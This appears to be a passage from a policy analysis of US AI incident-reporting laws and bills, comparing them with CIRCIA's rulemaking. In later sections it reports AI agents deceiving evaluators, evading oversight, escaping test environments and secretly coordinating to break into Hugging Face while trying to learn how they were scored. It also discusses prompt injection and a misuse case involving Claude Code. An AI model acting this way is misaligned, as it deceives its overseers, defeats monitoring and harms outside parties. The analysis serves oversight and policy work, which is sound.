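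One duty in the July text could apply before the mechanism is in place. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

The same bill contains a rule-dependent duty much like CIRCIA's. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed private organisation to assess their safety measures within a year of the Under Secretary first licensing one that has room for a client. The Under Secretary must issue regulations on licensing before granting any licences. If those regulations took four years, the assessments could not begin for at least that long.

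#### Whether 180 days is enough

The July text requires its regulations to go through the usual steps of proposal, public comment and final rule. CISA initially allowed 60 days for comments on the CIRCIA rule, and the White House may take up to 90 days to review a final draft. Together these would take 150 of the 180 days, leaving officials 30 days to write the proposal, read the comments and revise the text. The White House also usually reviews important proposals before publication.

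Commerce could shorten the comment period, and the White House might work faster. A rule for a handful of AI developers should also attract fewer comments than one for sixteen sectors of the economy. But the office responsible for the rule does not yet exist, and the July text would also require it to issue three sets of regulations within the same 180 days: minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks, licensing rules for the private assessors, and criteria for deciding when a modified model needs a new assessment. The Under Secretary would also have to set up two reporting channels in that time, one for incidents and one for developers' assessments of catastrophic risk.

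The July text removes one of the obstacles Boas Hayes described. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, so the office would not have to wait for the Senate to confirm its head.

### Keeping a fixed text up to date

The best argument for leaving the details to an agency is that AI changes faster than Congress can pass laws. The July FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. As training methods improve, developers will be able to build equally dangerous models with less computation, which the act would not cover. As computation becomes cheaper, the threshold could also cover models that have become ordinary. An agency could correct either problem by rule, while Congress might take years to change a threshold written into the statute.

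Mistakes in a statute are also hard to repair. The July text numbers its definitions but refers to some of them by letter, so its definition of a frontier developer points to a "subsection (l)" that does not exist. A court could probably work out that the drafters meant the twelfth definition, since l is the twelfth letter. If the mistake were in a rule, the agency could publish a correction.

This argument applies much more to the parts of a reporting law that go out of date quickly, such as a compute threshold, than to parts that hardly need updating, such as a 72-hour deadline or the requirement that a developer report the theft of its model weights. Congress could write the slow-changing parts into the statute and let an agency adjust the rest, provided that developers have to report under the original terms until the agency changes them.

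The July FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending on AI at least every two years, but may only raise them. That official could therefore exempt developers whose models had become ordinary, but could not cover a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The compute threshold cannot be lowered even though the bill requires the Under Secretary to consider more efficient training methods, which are a reason to lower it. To solve the problem, Congress would need to let the Under Secretary raise or lower the thresholds, perhaps within limits.

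New thresholds would also take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. This delay protects developers from sudden new duties, but it is long relative to the pace of AI development.

Congress could also allow the agency to issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before public comment and can change afterward. CISA could not use this procedure for its first CIRCIA rule because the act required it to publish a proposal.

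Commerce has already used this procedure for AI, publishing its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as an interim final rule on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reports that the Spring 2025 regulatory agenda, not released until September, included the department's plans to rescind parts of the framework. An interim final rule can therefore impose a duty quickly, but a new administration may not keep the rule.

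Agencies can also use interim rules to postpone duties. In December 2020 the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice published a final rule that treated certain public health emergencies as a danger to national security for immigration purposes. The rule never took effect. Their interim final rule, *Security Bars and Processing; Delay of Effective Date*, postponed its start again, to 31 December 2025, five years after the original rule was published.

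Once CISA has issued the final rule, CIRCIA requires it to publish a proposal before amending the rule, so CISA could not easily postpone the start without warning. A start date in the statute would better protect an AI reporting law against delay, since only Congress could move it.

Congress could deal with delay more directly by writing a workable default definition into the statute, which would apply from a set date unless the agency had replaced it. H.R. 9477, for example, could provide that if the Secretary has designated no models by day 180, the reporting duty covers every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Commerce could still replace this threshold with a better test based on capabilities, but developers would have to report in the meantime.

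If the default is stricter than the final rule they expect, companies will want the agency to hurry, and if it is laxer, they will be happy to wait. But a default that is too strict would swamp a new office with trivial reports, so the safest choice is probably a short list of events that nearly everyone agrees are serious.

### A bill signed in January 2027

Suppose the President signs an AI reporting law on 15 January 2027, and Congress has copied CIRCIA's timetable. If the agency takes as long as CISA did, it would publish its proposed rule on 4 February 2029. That is two weeks after the next presidential inauguration, so new appointees might want to start again. The final rule would be due on 4 August 2030, but the agency would not send its draft to the White House until 31 July 2031, and the White House would still be reviewing it on 10 September 2031.

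The next table compares this with the other designs. For the two designs with a 180-day deadline, the last column assumes that Commerce overruns by at least 13 months and 6 days, as CISA had by 10 November 2026. The last row uses California's interval of about three months between signing and the start of the duty.

| Design | Reports start if the agency is on time | Reports start if it overruns as CISA did |
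|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA's timetable | August 2030 or later | After 10 September 2031 |
| H.R. 9477, where a regulation decides who is covered | Around 14 July 2027 | After 20 August 2028 |
| July FRONTIER Act, where only the reporting mechanism is missing | By 14 July 2027 | After 20 August 2028, if the duty must wait for the mechanism |
| Start date in the statute, as in SB 53 | April 2027 | April 2027 |

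Suppose that in October 2027 a developer discovers that one of its models has copied its weights to a server outside the company. If the statute set a start date, the developer would have to report. Under H.R. 9477, it would have to report only if Commerce had already designated the model as covered. Under the July FRONTIER Act, if the reporting mechanism were late, the developer's lawyers could argue for staying silent, though some developers would report anyway. On CIRCIA's timetable, the duty to report would not begin for almost four more years, by which time the model would probably be long out of use.

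A 13-month overrun may be too pessimistic an estimate for a much smaller rule. If Commerce overran by the same proportion as CISA, about 31%, it would be only eight weeks late, and the duty would cover the October incident. Drafting a rule and answering comments take less time when the rule is smaller, but a funding lapse or a vacancy at the top of an agency can last just as long.

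## Defining who must report

CISA's proposed rule would require about 316,000 organisations to report serious cyber incidents. CISA had to decide how much of the economy to cover, and disputes over its decision helped to delay the rule. The FRONTIER Act is aimed at what Representative Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, calls a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). An AI law would apply to so few companies that leaving one out is a bigger danger than covering too many.

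### CISA's two-step test

An organisation would have to report only if it belonged to one of sixteen critical infrastructure sectors. It would also have to either exceed the federal small-business size standard for its industry or meet a criterion that CISA has written for its sector (Mayer Brown, 2024).

The critical infrastructure sectors include hotels, shopping centres and restaurants as well as power grids and water systems. CIRCIA describes a covered entity as one "in" a critical infrastructure sector, and CISA interprets this to include any organisation active in the sector, even if it owns no critical infrastructure.

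The Small Business Administration sets the size standards, which vary by industry. Some are based on number of employees and others on revenue. For example, according to Venable (2024), another law firm, software publishers would have to report if their revenue exceeded $47 million, and physician offices if theirs exceeded $16 million.

The sector criteria add smaller organisations whose failure could do serious harm. A water utility serving 20,000 people, for example, might fall well below the size standard but would still have to report, because the proposed rule covers water systems that serve more than 3,300 people. One information technology criterion covers companies that provide or support IT services for the federal government.

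### What the breadth costs and what it buys

CISA estimates that the rule would cover 316,244 organisations and cost $2.6 billion from 2023 to 2033, with industry bearing $1.4 billion and the federal government $1.2 billion. Industry's share averages about $4,400 per covered entity over the eleven years. Becoming familiar with the rule accounts for the largest part of that share, followed by keeping data and records, and reporting itself costs less than either.

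CISA expects 210,525 reports over the period. Even if no organisation reported more than once, a third of the covered entities would never file a report, but they would still have to pay somebody to read the rule. CISA also requested $116 million and 122 additional full-time employees for the programme, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents*. That is one new employee for every 2,600 covered entities.

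Companies and trade groups objected that the size test measures how much business a company does, which is a poor guide to how much the country depends on it. If ransomware shuts down a large hotel company's booking system, the company loses money and its guests are stranded, but national security is unaffected. They also argued that Congress had meant to cover fewer organisations. The act requires CISA to weigh factors, such as the likely harm from an organisation's disruption, that appear meant to identify critical companies. A test that covers every large company in a sector doesn't seem to separate the critical ones from the rest.

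CISA reasoned that size is a reasonable proxy for the consequences of an incident, since larger organisations tend to have more customers and a larger market share. They are also more likely to have enough staff to report an incident while responding to it. A company can also look up its size standard, but it might spend months disputing whether it is critical.

Broad coverage also serves the purpose of the reports, since a hotel company's report can help CISA warn a hospital about the same attackers. This weakens the complaint about national importance, but it doesn't mean CISA needs a report from every large hotel company. A sample might reveal the same campaign, and past some point extra reports mostly add to analysts' workload.

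Dropping the size test might not reduce the number of covered entities much. CRN's *CISA*, a news report on the proposal, reports that 310,855 of the covered entities, about 98%, are small entities under CISA's analysis. The size test covers only businesses that exceed the small-business standard, so these figures suggest that most covered entities are included through the sector criteria. Making the list much shorter would require narrowing those criteria as well.

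### How the AI laws and bills draw the line

The FRONTIER Act's basic test is a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. A thousand chips that each performed 10^15 operations a second would take a little over three years to reach it, and a hundred thousand would take less than twelve days. A developer can therefore calculate before training starts whether the law will apply.

In the July 2026 text on Representative Trahan's website, the count of operations includes those used for later fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results). If a developer used 6 × 10^25 operations for the original training run and 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, and the model would exceed the threshold.

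Anyone who trains such a model would have to report critical safety incidents. Heavier duties depend on the developer's total revenue and its total spending on AI development over the preceding 36 months, with affiliates included in both. The duties accumulate from one tier to the next, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026).

| Tier in the July text | Test | Main duties added |
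|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Report critical safety incidents; publish a report on each new model |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register with Commerce |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed private organisation for continuing assessment |

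*Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that the top tier contains roughly five companies. It also explains why the lowest tier has no revenue test. The June draft relied on revenue alone, so a well-funded lab with no sales could have trained frontier models without any obligation to the government. The post calls this the "Ilya loophole", an apparent reference to Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars before it had a product.

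The July text closes the loophole for incident reports but leaves it open for the heavier duties, which apply only to large developers. To count as large, a developer must meet both the revenue test and the spending test. A lab that spent $20 billion on AI and sold nothing would have to report incidents, but it would not have to hire an auditor or register. If Congress wants those duties to depend on how dangerous a developer's work is, it could count a developer as large if it meets either test.

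California's SB 53 also sets its basic threshold at 10^26 operations and requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents. It reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws that include incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The June federal draft largely followed the states' definitions, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the draft's revenue threshold for frontier developers among the changes. Dropping that threshold in July therefore brought the federal bill closer to California's law.

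Representative Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act could again change which developers must report, but the July thresholds are the ones to use until its full text is published. Hashim and colleagues call the revision the least prescriptive of the three main proposals, but they are referring to the duties it would impose, which doesn't show which developers it would cover.

Under H.R. 9477, the Secretary of Commerce would determine who must report by setting "capability or other thresholds" in regulation. The bill would require the Secretary to give particular weight to whether a model can do the things that developers would have to report, such as evading human oversight or helping somebody build a biological weapon. The words "or other" would let Commerce begin with a compute threshold and add capability tests later.

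### A lab, a fine-tuner and a cloud host

The next table shows how these tests apply to three companies, assuming that the final CIRCIA rule keeps the proposed criteria and that the cloud host does not train its own frontier models.

| Company | CIRCIA (proposed rule) | July FRONTIER Act | SB 53 | H.R. 9477 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI lab | Must report cyber incidents | Must report | Must report | Must report once Commerce designates it |
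| Small firm that fine-tunes a powerful open-weight model | Must report cyber incidents only if it meets a sector criterion | Unclear | Probably exempt | Must report only if Commerce finds that its changes took the model over a threshold |
| Cloud company that stores another firm's model weights | Must report cyber incidents | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

#### The leading lab

AI is not one of the sixteen critical infrastructure sectors, but a company that sells access to its models would almost certainly belong to the information technology sector. If the Small Business Administration classifies it as a software publisher, the size threshold is $47 million in revenue, according to Venable, and the leading labs earn billions. A lab that sells its models to federal agencies would probably also meet the criterion for companies that provide IT services to the government. CISA could therefore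 drop the size test from the final rule and still cover most leading labs.

A lab with little or no revenue is a harder case. The Small Business Administration generally averages a company's revenue over five years, so a lab that earned $150 million in its fifth year and nothing before that would average $30 million and still count as small. CIRCIA's size test has the same loophole as the June AI draft. The lab might still meet a sector criterion if it had federal customers. Another criterion covers developers of software with privileged access to computing resources. That software could include an AI agent that operates its user's computer, though CISA did not write the criterion with agents in mind.

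Being a covered entity would matter most if outsiders broke in and stole the lab's model weights. CIRCIA covers only cyber incidents, so the lab would not have to tell CISA that a model had deceived its testers. Requiring that report would take an AI reporting law.

#### The small fine-tuner

Suppose a firm with fifteen employees downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights. The developer trained it with 3 × 10^26 operations. The firm fine-tunes it with another 10^22, about one thirty-thousandth as many, and in the process undoes the training that made the model refuse to help with cyberattacks.

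The July FRONTIER Act does not make clear whether this firm is a frontier developer. The modified model exceeds the computing threshold if the original training counts, and the bill's definition includes both the original run and later changes to "a preceding foundation model". But the firm itself used very little computing power. If the original training counts towards the firm's total, everybody who adapts a large open-weight model at home could become a frontier developer. Otherwise, the firm has no duty to report, however dangerous its version is. SB 53 is clearer because it counts the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use, which would probably exempt the firm.

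H.R. 9477 directly addresses fine-tuning by covering a firm that substantially modifies a covered model in a way that the Secretary determines "causes the model to meet a threshold". This wording fits a firm that takes a weak model and makes it dangerous. It fits less well when the original model may already have met the threshold, because the firm could argue that its changes didn't cause the model to meet it. The Secretary would also have to know about the modification before determining its effect, and a small firm has little reason to draw attention to itself.

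The original developer can't be relied on to fill the gap. Under the FRONTIER Act it must report incidents involving its own frontier models, but it is unclear whether a copy that someone else has altered still counts as its model. The developer also can't see what happens on other people's computers. If it is based abroad, Commerce may have trouble enforcing even a clear duty to report.

#### The cloud host

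Suppose intruders break into a cloud company and copy the weights of a model that a lab stores there. Under CIRCIA, the cloud company would probably be a covered entity because of its size or its federal customers, and would have to report a serious intrusion to CISA. But it may not know that the intruders took a frontier model, because a host can often see that somebody has opened a customer's storage without being able to tell what the files contain.

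None of the AI laws and bills in the table would require the host to report the theft. The FRONTIER Act's duty covers incidents involving "a frontier model of such developer", so even a cloud company that trains frontier models would have to report only incidents involving its own models. The lab must report, but its 72 hours begin when it has learned enough to form a reasonable belief. If the host takes ten days to tell the lab, Commerce could first hear of the theft on the thirteenth day without anyone having broken the law.

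A lab can reduce this delay by requiring prompt notice in its contract with the host. CISA would also allow a covered entity to have a third party submit its report, and an AI law could let the host file for the lab. But a lab might not insist on prompt notice if its host is also one of its main investors, and a host that is allowed to file wouldn't have to. It would be simpler to require any company that stores frontier model weights for a developer to report their theft. Few companies can run such models on a large scale, so this would add few reporters.

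### What a compute line misses and what a capability line costs

A compute threshold is a rough guide to danger, and it will become less reliable as training becomes more efficient. Developers can also avoid it unintentionally. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability. If the large model took 5 × 10^26 operations to train and the small one took 2 × 10^25, the small model would be well below the threshold. The July text of the FRONTIER Act counts the computing power used to train and modify a model, but does not mention the power used to train another model whose answers served as training examples.

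The count also excludes computing power that a model uses while it runs. A developer can let a model reason for longer or run many copies together, which may produce much more capable results than you would expect from the training figure. The bill also covers only foundation models, which are general-purpose, so a specialised model for designing proteins would be exempt no matter how much computing power went into it or how useful it was for making a toxin.

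A capability threshold could cover all of these, but disputes would be hard to avoid. Suppose Commerce covers any model that can complete half of a set of cyberattack exercises. A developer reports a score of 46%, but outside testers give the same model more time and better software tools, and it scores 55%. Commerce must then decide which test conditions count, and the developer has a commercial reason to defend the lower score. The dispute could recur with every update, because a few weeks of extra training might raise the model's score above the threshold.

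Timing is also a problem, because a developer knows its compute total as it trains but may learn of a dangerous capability only when something goes wrong. If an unexpectedly capable model broke into another company's network before anyone had tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks, the developer could argue that the model had not yet met the threshold. Under H.R. 9477, whether the model was covered would depend on what Commerce had designated. If Commerce had to name each model in a regulation, developers could release several new versions before the designation took effect. If it designated every model above a set score, the duty to report could apply as soon as the developer knew the score.

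CIRCIA's structure suggests a way to combine the two. Its size test is easy to apply but somewhat crude, like a compute threshold, and its sector criteria cover smaller organisations that could do serious harm. An AI law could similarly cover any developer above 10^26 operations and let Commerce add models below that threshold if tests showed they were dangerous. Developers above the threshold would have to report without waiting for tests, so a dispute over a borderline score would delay reports only from smaller developers. The FRONTIER Act has no way to add models below its compute threshold, because Commerce may only raise it. H.R. 9477 would allow a second route like this but leave Commerce to create it.

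### When only a few companies report

CISA has about 60,000 covered entities for each company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. This difference removes most of the reason to narrow an AI law's coverage. Covering ten developers whose models turn out to be harmless would impose little burden, since each already employs people who track its training runs and would seldom have a critical safety incident to report. Covering ten thousand hotel companies unnecessarily would burden the companies and the agency much more.

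A gap in reporting does more harm in AI, however. CISA loses one source among hundreds of thousands if a large company wrongly decides that CIRCIA does not apply to it, and may learn of the same attackers from another victim. If one of five leading AI labs is exempt, the receiving agency loses one of its five sources on the most advanced models, and the other labs may never encounter the same fault or may discover it only much later.

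A law that reaches beyond the original developers could again cover too many people. Many thousands of people and companies fine-tune open-weight models, mostly for harmless purposes such as answering customers' questions in a particular style. Requiring all of them to study a reporting law would give a much smaller agency the same problem CISA has. It would be better to base the duty to report on what the modification does. The law could require reports from firms that remove a model's safeguards or give it a dangerous new ability, and exempt firms that only train it to answer customers' questions.

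Even a clear definition of who must report is of limited use if the agency doesn't know which developers meet it. Under the July FRONTIER Act, large frontier developers must register with Commerce, which publishes a list of them. Developers in the lowest tier must report incidents but need not register. A new lab could cross 10^26 operations without anyone in Commerce noticing, and if it then failed to report an incident, Commerce couldn't tell that apart from having no incident to report. A one-page notice from every developer that starts a training run above the threshold would tell the agency who they are and how to reach them.

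## Defining which events must be reported

Under CIRCIA, a company has to report a cyber incident only after it has affected the company's systems or operations. Drafters of AI laws disagree about whether to wait that long. California mostly does, but one bill in Congress would also make developers report disasters that were avoided only by luck, and models that could help someone do great damage, even if those models haven't caused any harm.

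### The four impacts in CISA's proposed rule

CISA would treat a cyber incident as substantial, and therefore reportable, if it led to any one of four impacts on the covered entity:

1. a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in its information systems or network;
2. a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations;
3. a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods and services;
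4. unauthorised access to its systems or private information through a supplier, such as a cloud company, or through a tampered product.

The first impact covers stealing data, altering it and locking its owner out of it. Whether the loss is "substantial" depends partly on how much data the intruders reached and how long the incident lasted. A company would not normally have to report an attack that took its website down for a few minutes, but an email provider whose website is its product might have to.

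One of CISA's examples of the second impact is an intrusion that makes a release of hazardous chemicals noticeably more likely. The company would have to report the intrusion even if no chemicals escaped.

The fourth impact has the lowest threshold, because any unauthorised access through a supplier counts, however little the intruders did with it. CISA justifies this by pointing to attacks such as the one on SolarWinds, which may do little damage at most of the companies they reach but a great deal to the country as a whole. CISA can't measure how far such an attack has spread unless the lightly affected victims report too.

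A company would have to report if it reasonably believes that someone may have caused the impact without lawful authority, even if it has not yet established the cause.

### What the proposed rule leaves out

The proposed rule excludes three kinds of event. The first is lawful government activity, such as a search under a warrant. The second is an incident that somebody causes in good faith while acting on a specific request from the system's owner or operator, such as when a contractor misconfigures a device and causes an outage, or a security firm's authorised break-in test accidentally knocks out a system. The owner must have given permission beforehand, so this exclusion doesn't cover a hacker who breaks in and later claims it was research. The third is a threat to disrupt a company's systems unless it pays, although the separate duty to report ransom payments still applies.

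Companies also do not have to report near misses, such as a blocked phishing email or malicious software that their antivirus program caught in time. Congress excluded any event that "imminently, but not actually" endangers a system from CIRCIA's definition of a cyber incident. A federal council that works to align reporting rules had proposed a broader model definition, which included incidents still under investigation that could reasonably lead to harm. CISA used much of that definition but left out those incidents, because the act requires the impact to have occurred.

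CISA accepts that covering potential harm makes good policy sense in some settings. But it reads the act as letting it raise but not lower the reporting threshold, so it could not have added near misses to the rule. If Congress wants an agency to collect reports of near misses involving AI, it has to say so in the statute.

### Whether the wording would flood CISA

One objection to the proposed rule is that it would produce many reports of minor incidents. The first two impacts must be "substantial" or "serious", but the last two have no such qualifier. Under a literal reading of the rule, a company would have to report losing email for an hour, because the outage disrupts its ability to do business.

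CISA responds that the word "substantial" in "substantial cyber incident" also sets a minimum for disruptions, so short outages would typically not count. However, this limit appears in the explanation that accompanies the rule, not in the definition itself. CISA also encourages companies that are unsure to report anyway or to call and ask, and many cautious lawyers will choose to report.

Some commenters wanted to limit the reporting requirement to incidents that affect critical systems. CISA rejected this because companies would first have to decide which of their systems were critical, and because an attack on an apparently unimportant system can still stop a company's work.

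CISA's forecast of 210,525 reports from 2023 to 2033 looks manageable. It includes ransom payment reports and supplemental reports, so the number of incidents would be lower. If reporting had begun in January 2026, CISA would receive an average of about 26,000 reports a year, or 72 a day, and each covered entity would file about once in twelve years. But the forecast depends on companies interpreting the definition as CISA does. If every covered entity also filed one unnecessary report a year, CISA would receive another 316,000, twelve times the number it expects.

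### When the AI is the source

CIRCIA's definition of a reportable incident does not require a human attacker, so it would cover a break-in by an AI agent. But the company that suffers the impact is the one that must report, so the agent's developer would not have to report unless the break-in also harmed its own systems or business.

Federal agencies at first approached AI mainly as another kind of system to defend. At a CISA exercise, more than 50 AI experts from government and industry practised responding to incidents that endangered an AI system, the systems connected with it or the information they held, according to SecurityWeek. A later NIST presentation from May 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), listed several roles that AI can play in an incident, such as being the victim or target, or making an attacker's phishing messages more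 convincing.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) defines a control incident as one in which AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits or security measures their operator has set. These can include task limits and measures that keep humans in charge. An incident counts even if it affects no one outside the company.

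The AI is the source of a control incident, and a computer system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, so one event can be both. For example, an AI agent might break into another company's network without permission. But an agent can also make an unauthorised payment, move machinery or contact outsiders without breaking into anything, and CIRCIA's definition would miss most such cases.

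#### Actions that an attacker directs

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. In prompt injection, an attacker hides commands in a web page that an agent will read. Under the guidance, an agent that obeys those commands is following instructions, so its actions are not the primary cause of a control incident. The same applies to a model with a deliberately planted backdoor.

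The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. After a prompt injection, the developer needs to stop the agent from following outsiders' instructions, whereas an agent that exceeds its limits unprompted may need retraining or closer supervision. But a reporting law that covered only control incidents would miss serious misuse. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which a state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign. The case would not count as a control incident because the attackers were directing the tool, yet Anthropic knew things about it that the victims did not.

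A developer may also be unable to tell at first whether an agent acted unprompted or obeyed a hidden command. CISA's approach to unknown causes would work here too, letting the developer report the event before identifying the cause.

#### Near misses in the guidance

The guidance defines a control near miss as an event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident but did not become one, regardless of what prevented it. For example, an agent's attempt to leave its test environment can count as a near miss if a firewall stops it. Hoefer argues that near misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident shows what failed once.

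Such a broad definition would be harder to use in a law than in voluntary guidance, where a developer can ignore trivial cases. NIST, NSA and CISA ask each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses, and leave work on severity scores for the future. Until there is a shared scale, one lab might report every blocked attempt and another only the most alarming ones.

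### The AI definitions clause by clause

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) sets out in full. The July text of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925 on LegiScan) has the same four but changes two. The AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) uses the term "reportable activity" and covers much more.

| Event | SB 53 | July FRONTIER Act | H.R. 9477 |
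|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights, or unauthorised access to them | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Always | Always; also attempted theft with a credible prospect of success |
| Loss of control | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Always | Covers attempts to evade oversight, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access |
| Deception of the developer | If it subverts controls or monitoring and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same as SB 53 | Covers attempts to deceive evaluators or operators |
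| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | No separate clause |
| Dangerous capabilities | No | No | Yes |
| Near misses | No | No | If only luck prevented a serious risk |

Under California's SB 53, a developer that discovers spies have copied its model weights does not have to report the theft unless it results in death or injury. The developer may never learn of such harm, because the thieves will run the model on their own computers. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, according to Sidhu and colleagues. An earlier version of the act set the threshold at death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage.

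The clause on catastrophic harm adds little early warning. Both SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act define a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The government would hear of a disaster on that scale without a report, although it might not know that an AI model was involved.

The July FRONTIER Act covers stolen weights by dropping the injury condition, but its remaining wording is vague. "Unauthorized access" could include an employee who opens a file of weights without permission and then closes it. The bill's definitions do not include "loss of control", so lawyers could argue either way about whether the term covers an agent that exceeds its limits for ten minutes and then stops when the developer tells it to.

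#### Capabilities

H.R. 9477 requires developers to report certain model capabilities as well as a model's actions. It covers capabilities that could materially help with cyberattacks on important systems, or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, at a level that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Developers must also report a model that shows, unprompted, that it can greatly speed up AI research, if they believe the consequences could be serious. The Secretary of Commerce could add further categories by rule.

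A capability is odd to report as an incident because it has no obvious beginning or end. The clause on cyberattacks may already apply to most new frontier models, since the October guidance advises developers to design their security on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. In practice, the clause would therefore work more like a requirement to file a notice for each new model. Such a notice could reach the government before the model's public release, which no report of actual harm can do. The bill does not specify whether a slightly more capable version needs another notice.

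#### Near misses averted by luck

The near-miss clause in H.R. 9477 is narrower than the one in the guidance. It applies when one of the listed events was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk, and only something unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented it. The bill's examples include a third party's conduct and a user's lack of skill or of bad intent.

Suppose a developer accidentally leaves its model weights open to the internet for a weekend, and its logs show that nobody found them. CIRCIA, SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act would not require a report, because nobody stole the weights or tried to. The exposure isn't a control near miss either, because no agent did anything. H.R. 9477 would require a report if theft had been reasonably likely.

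This test selects the near misses that matter most, because nothing the developer did would prevent harm if the same thing happened again. It also spares developers from reporting every time their safeguards worked. Its weakness is that the developer decides what counts as luck. For example, if an engineer happens to notice the open files on Sunday night, the company may describe the discovery as the result of monitoring.

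### Behaviour in tests

Many AI incidents happen during testing because developers know least about a model then and often give it the most freedom. They may run an agent for hours on one task, with light supervision and without some of the safeguards that customers' versions will have. According to *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026), the October guidance especially concerns unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards.

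Some tests are meant to provoke bad behaviour. For example, a tester might leave a fake password where an agent can find it and see whether the agent uses it. A lab can run such a test thousands of times, and the government would learn very little from a separate report each time the agent used the password. Requiring those reports would also give developers a reason to test less.

SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act exempt deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit" it. In both texts, the exemption applies only to the deception clause, so the July FRONTIER Act would still require a report if a model actually escaped its developer's control during a test.

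The main exemption in H.R. 9477 covers all the behaviour in the bill's clause on evading human control, if three conditions are met. The behaviour must result solely from a test designed to elicit it, the model must not be in production deployment, and the behaviour must not indicate that the model would do something similar in deployment. The last condition is hard to satisfy honestly, because developers usually run these tests to find out how a model will behave in deployment. A developer that takes the condition seriously might have to report many of its most worrying results, but a less scrupulous developer could avoid reporting such results by calling them artificial.

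All three texts also leave room for argument about what a test was designed to elicit. A cybersecurity test is supposed to make an agent hack something. If the agent then hacks a company unrelated to the test, the developer could claim that hacking was the behaviour the test was designed to elicit.

CIRCIA's exclusion for good-faith work applies only if the owner or operator of the system gave permission beforehand, which suggests two ways to close this gap. An AI law could require developers to write down before a test which behaviour they mean to provoke. Its exemption could also stop applying as soon as an agent acted on an outside system whose owner had not agreed to take part.

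### The visa applications and the Hugging Face break-in

Two events from 2026 show how much depends on the definition of a reportable event. In May and August, Anthropic's model filed its 20 visa applications on the real government form instead of the practice copy. The State Department said its systems were never compromised, and Hoefer thinks the episode closely resembles a control incident.

In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in an August 2026 investigation that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluators scored the test.

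The table shows how each definition would probably apply, based on its wording rather than official rulings, and assuming that the law covers the developer and its model. It includes the EU AI Act for comparison. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" requires death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

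| Definition | Visa applications | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (proposed rule) | Not reportable | Hugging Face would probably report it, if it is a covered entity |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Not reportable | Reportable only if it meets the deception clause or injured somebody |
| July FRONTIER Act | Unclear; depends on the meaning of "loss of control" | Probably reportable as loss of control |
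| H.R. 9477 | Arguably reportable as unauthorised access | Probably reportable |
| October guidance (voluntary) | Probably a control incident | Control incident and cybersecurity incident |
| EU AI Act | Not reportable | Probably not reportable, unless it seriously harmed property |

The visa applications injured nobody and damaged nothing, so a law that requires reports only after harm would not cover them. Other developers could still learn from them, since any agent with a broken practice site and a live internet connection might do the same. Under H.R. 9477, the main doubt is whether using a public form counts as "unauthorized access". The exemption for tests would not apply, because Anthropic had not designed the test to make the model file real applications.

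The message board makes it a close call whether SB 53 would require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face case. Agents that secretly coordinate while their developer believes they are isolated may be using "deceptive techniques" to subvert its monitoring. But OpenAI would also have to conclude that this demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, and a company has little reason to reach that conclusion about its own product. H.R. 9477 covers the case more clearly. Even if OpenAI persuaded Commerce that the bill's exemption for tests applied, that exemption does not extend to the clause on cyber capabilities.

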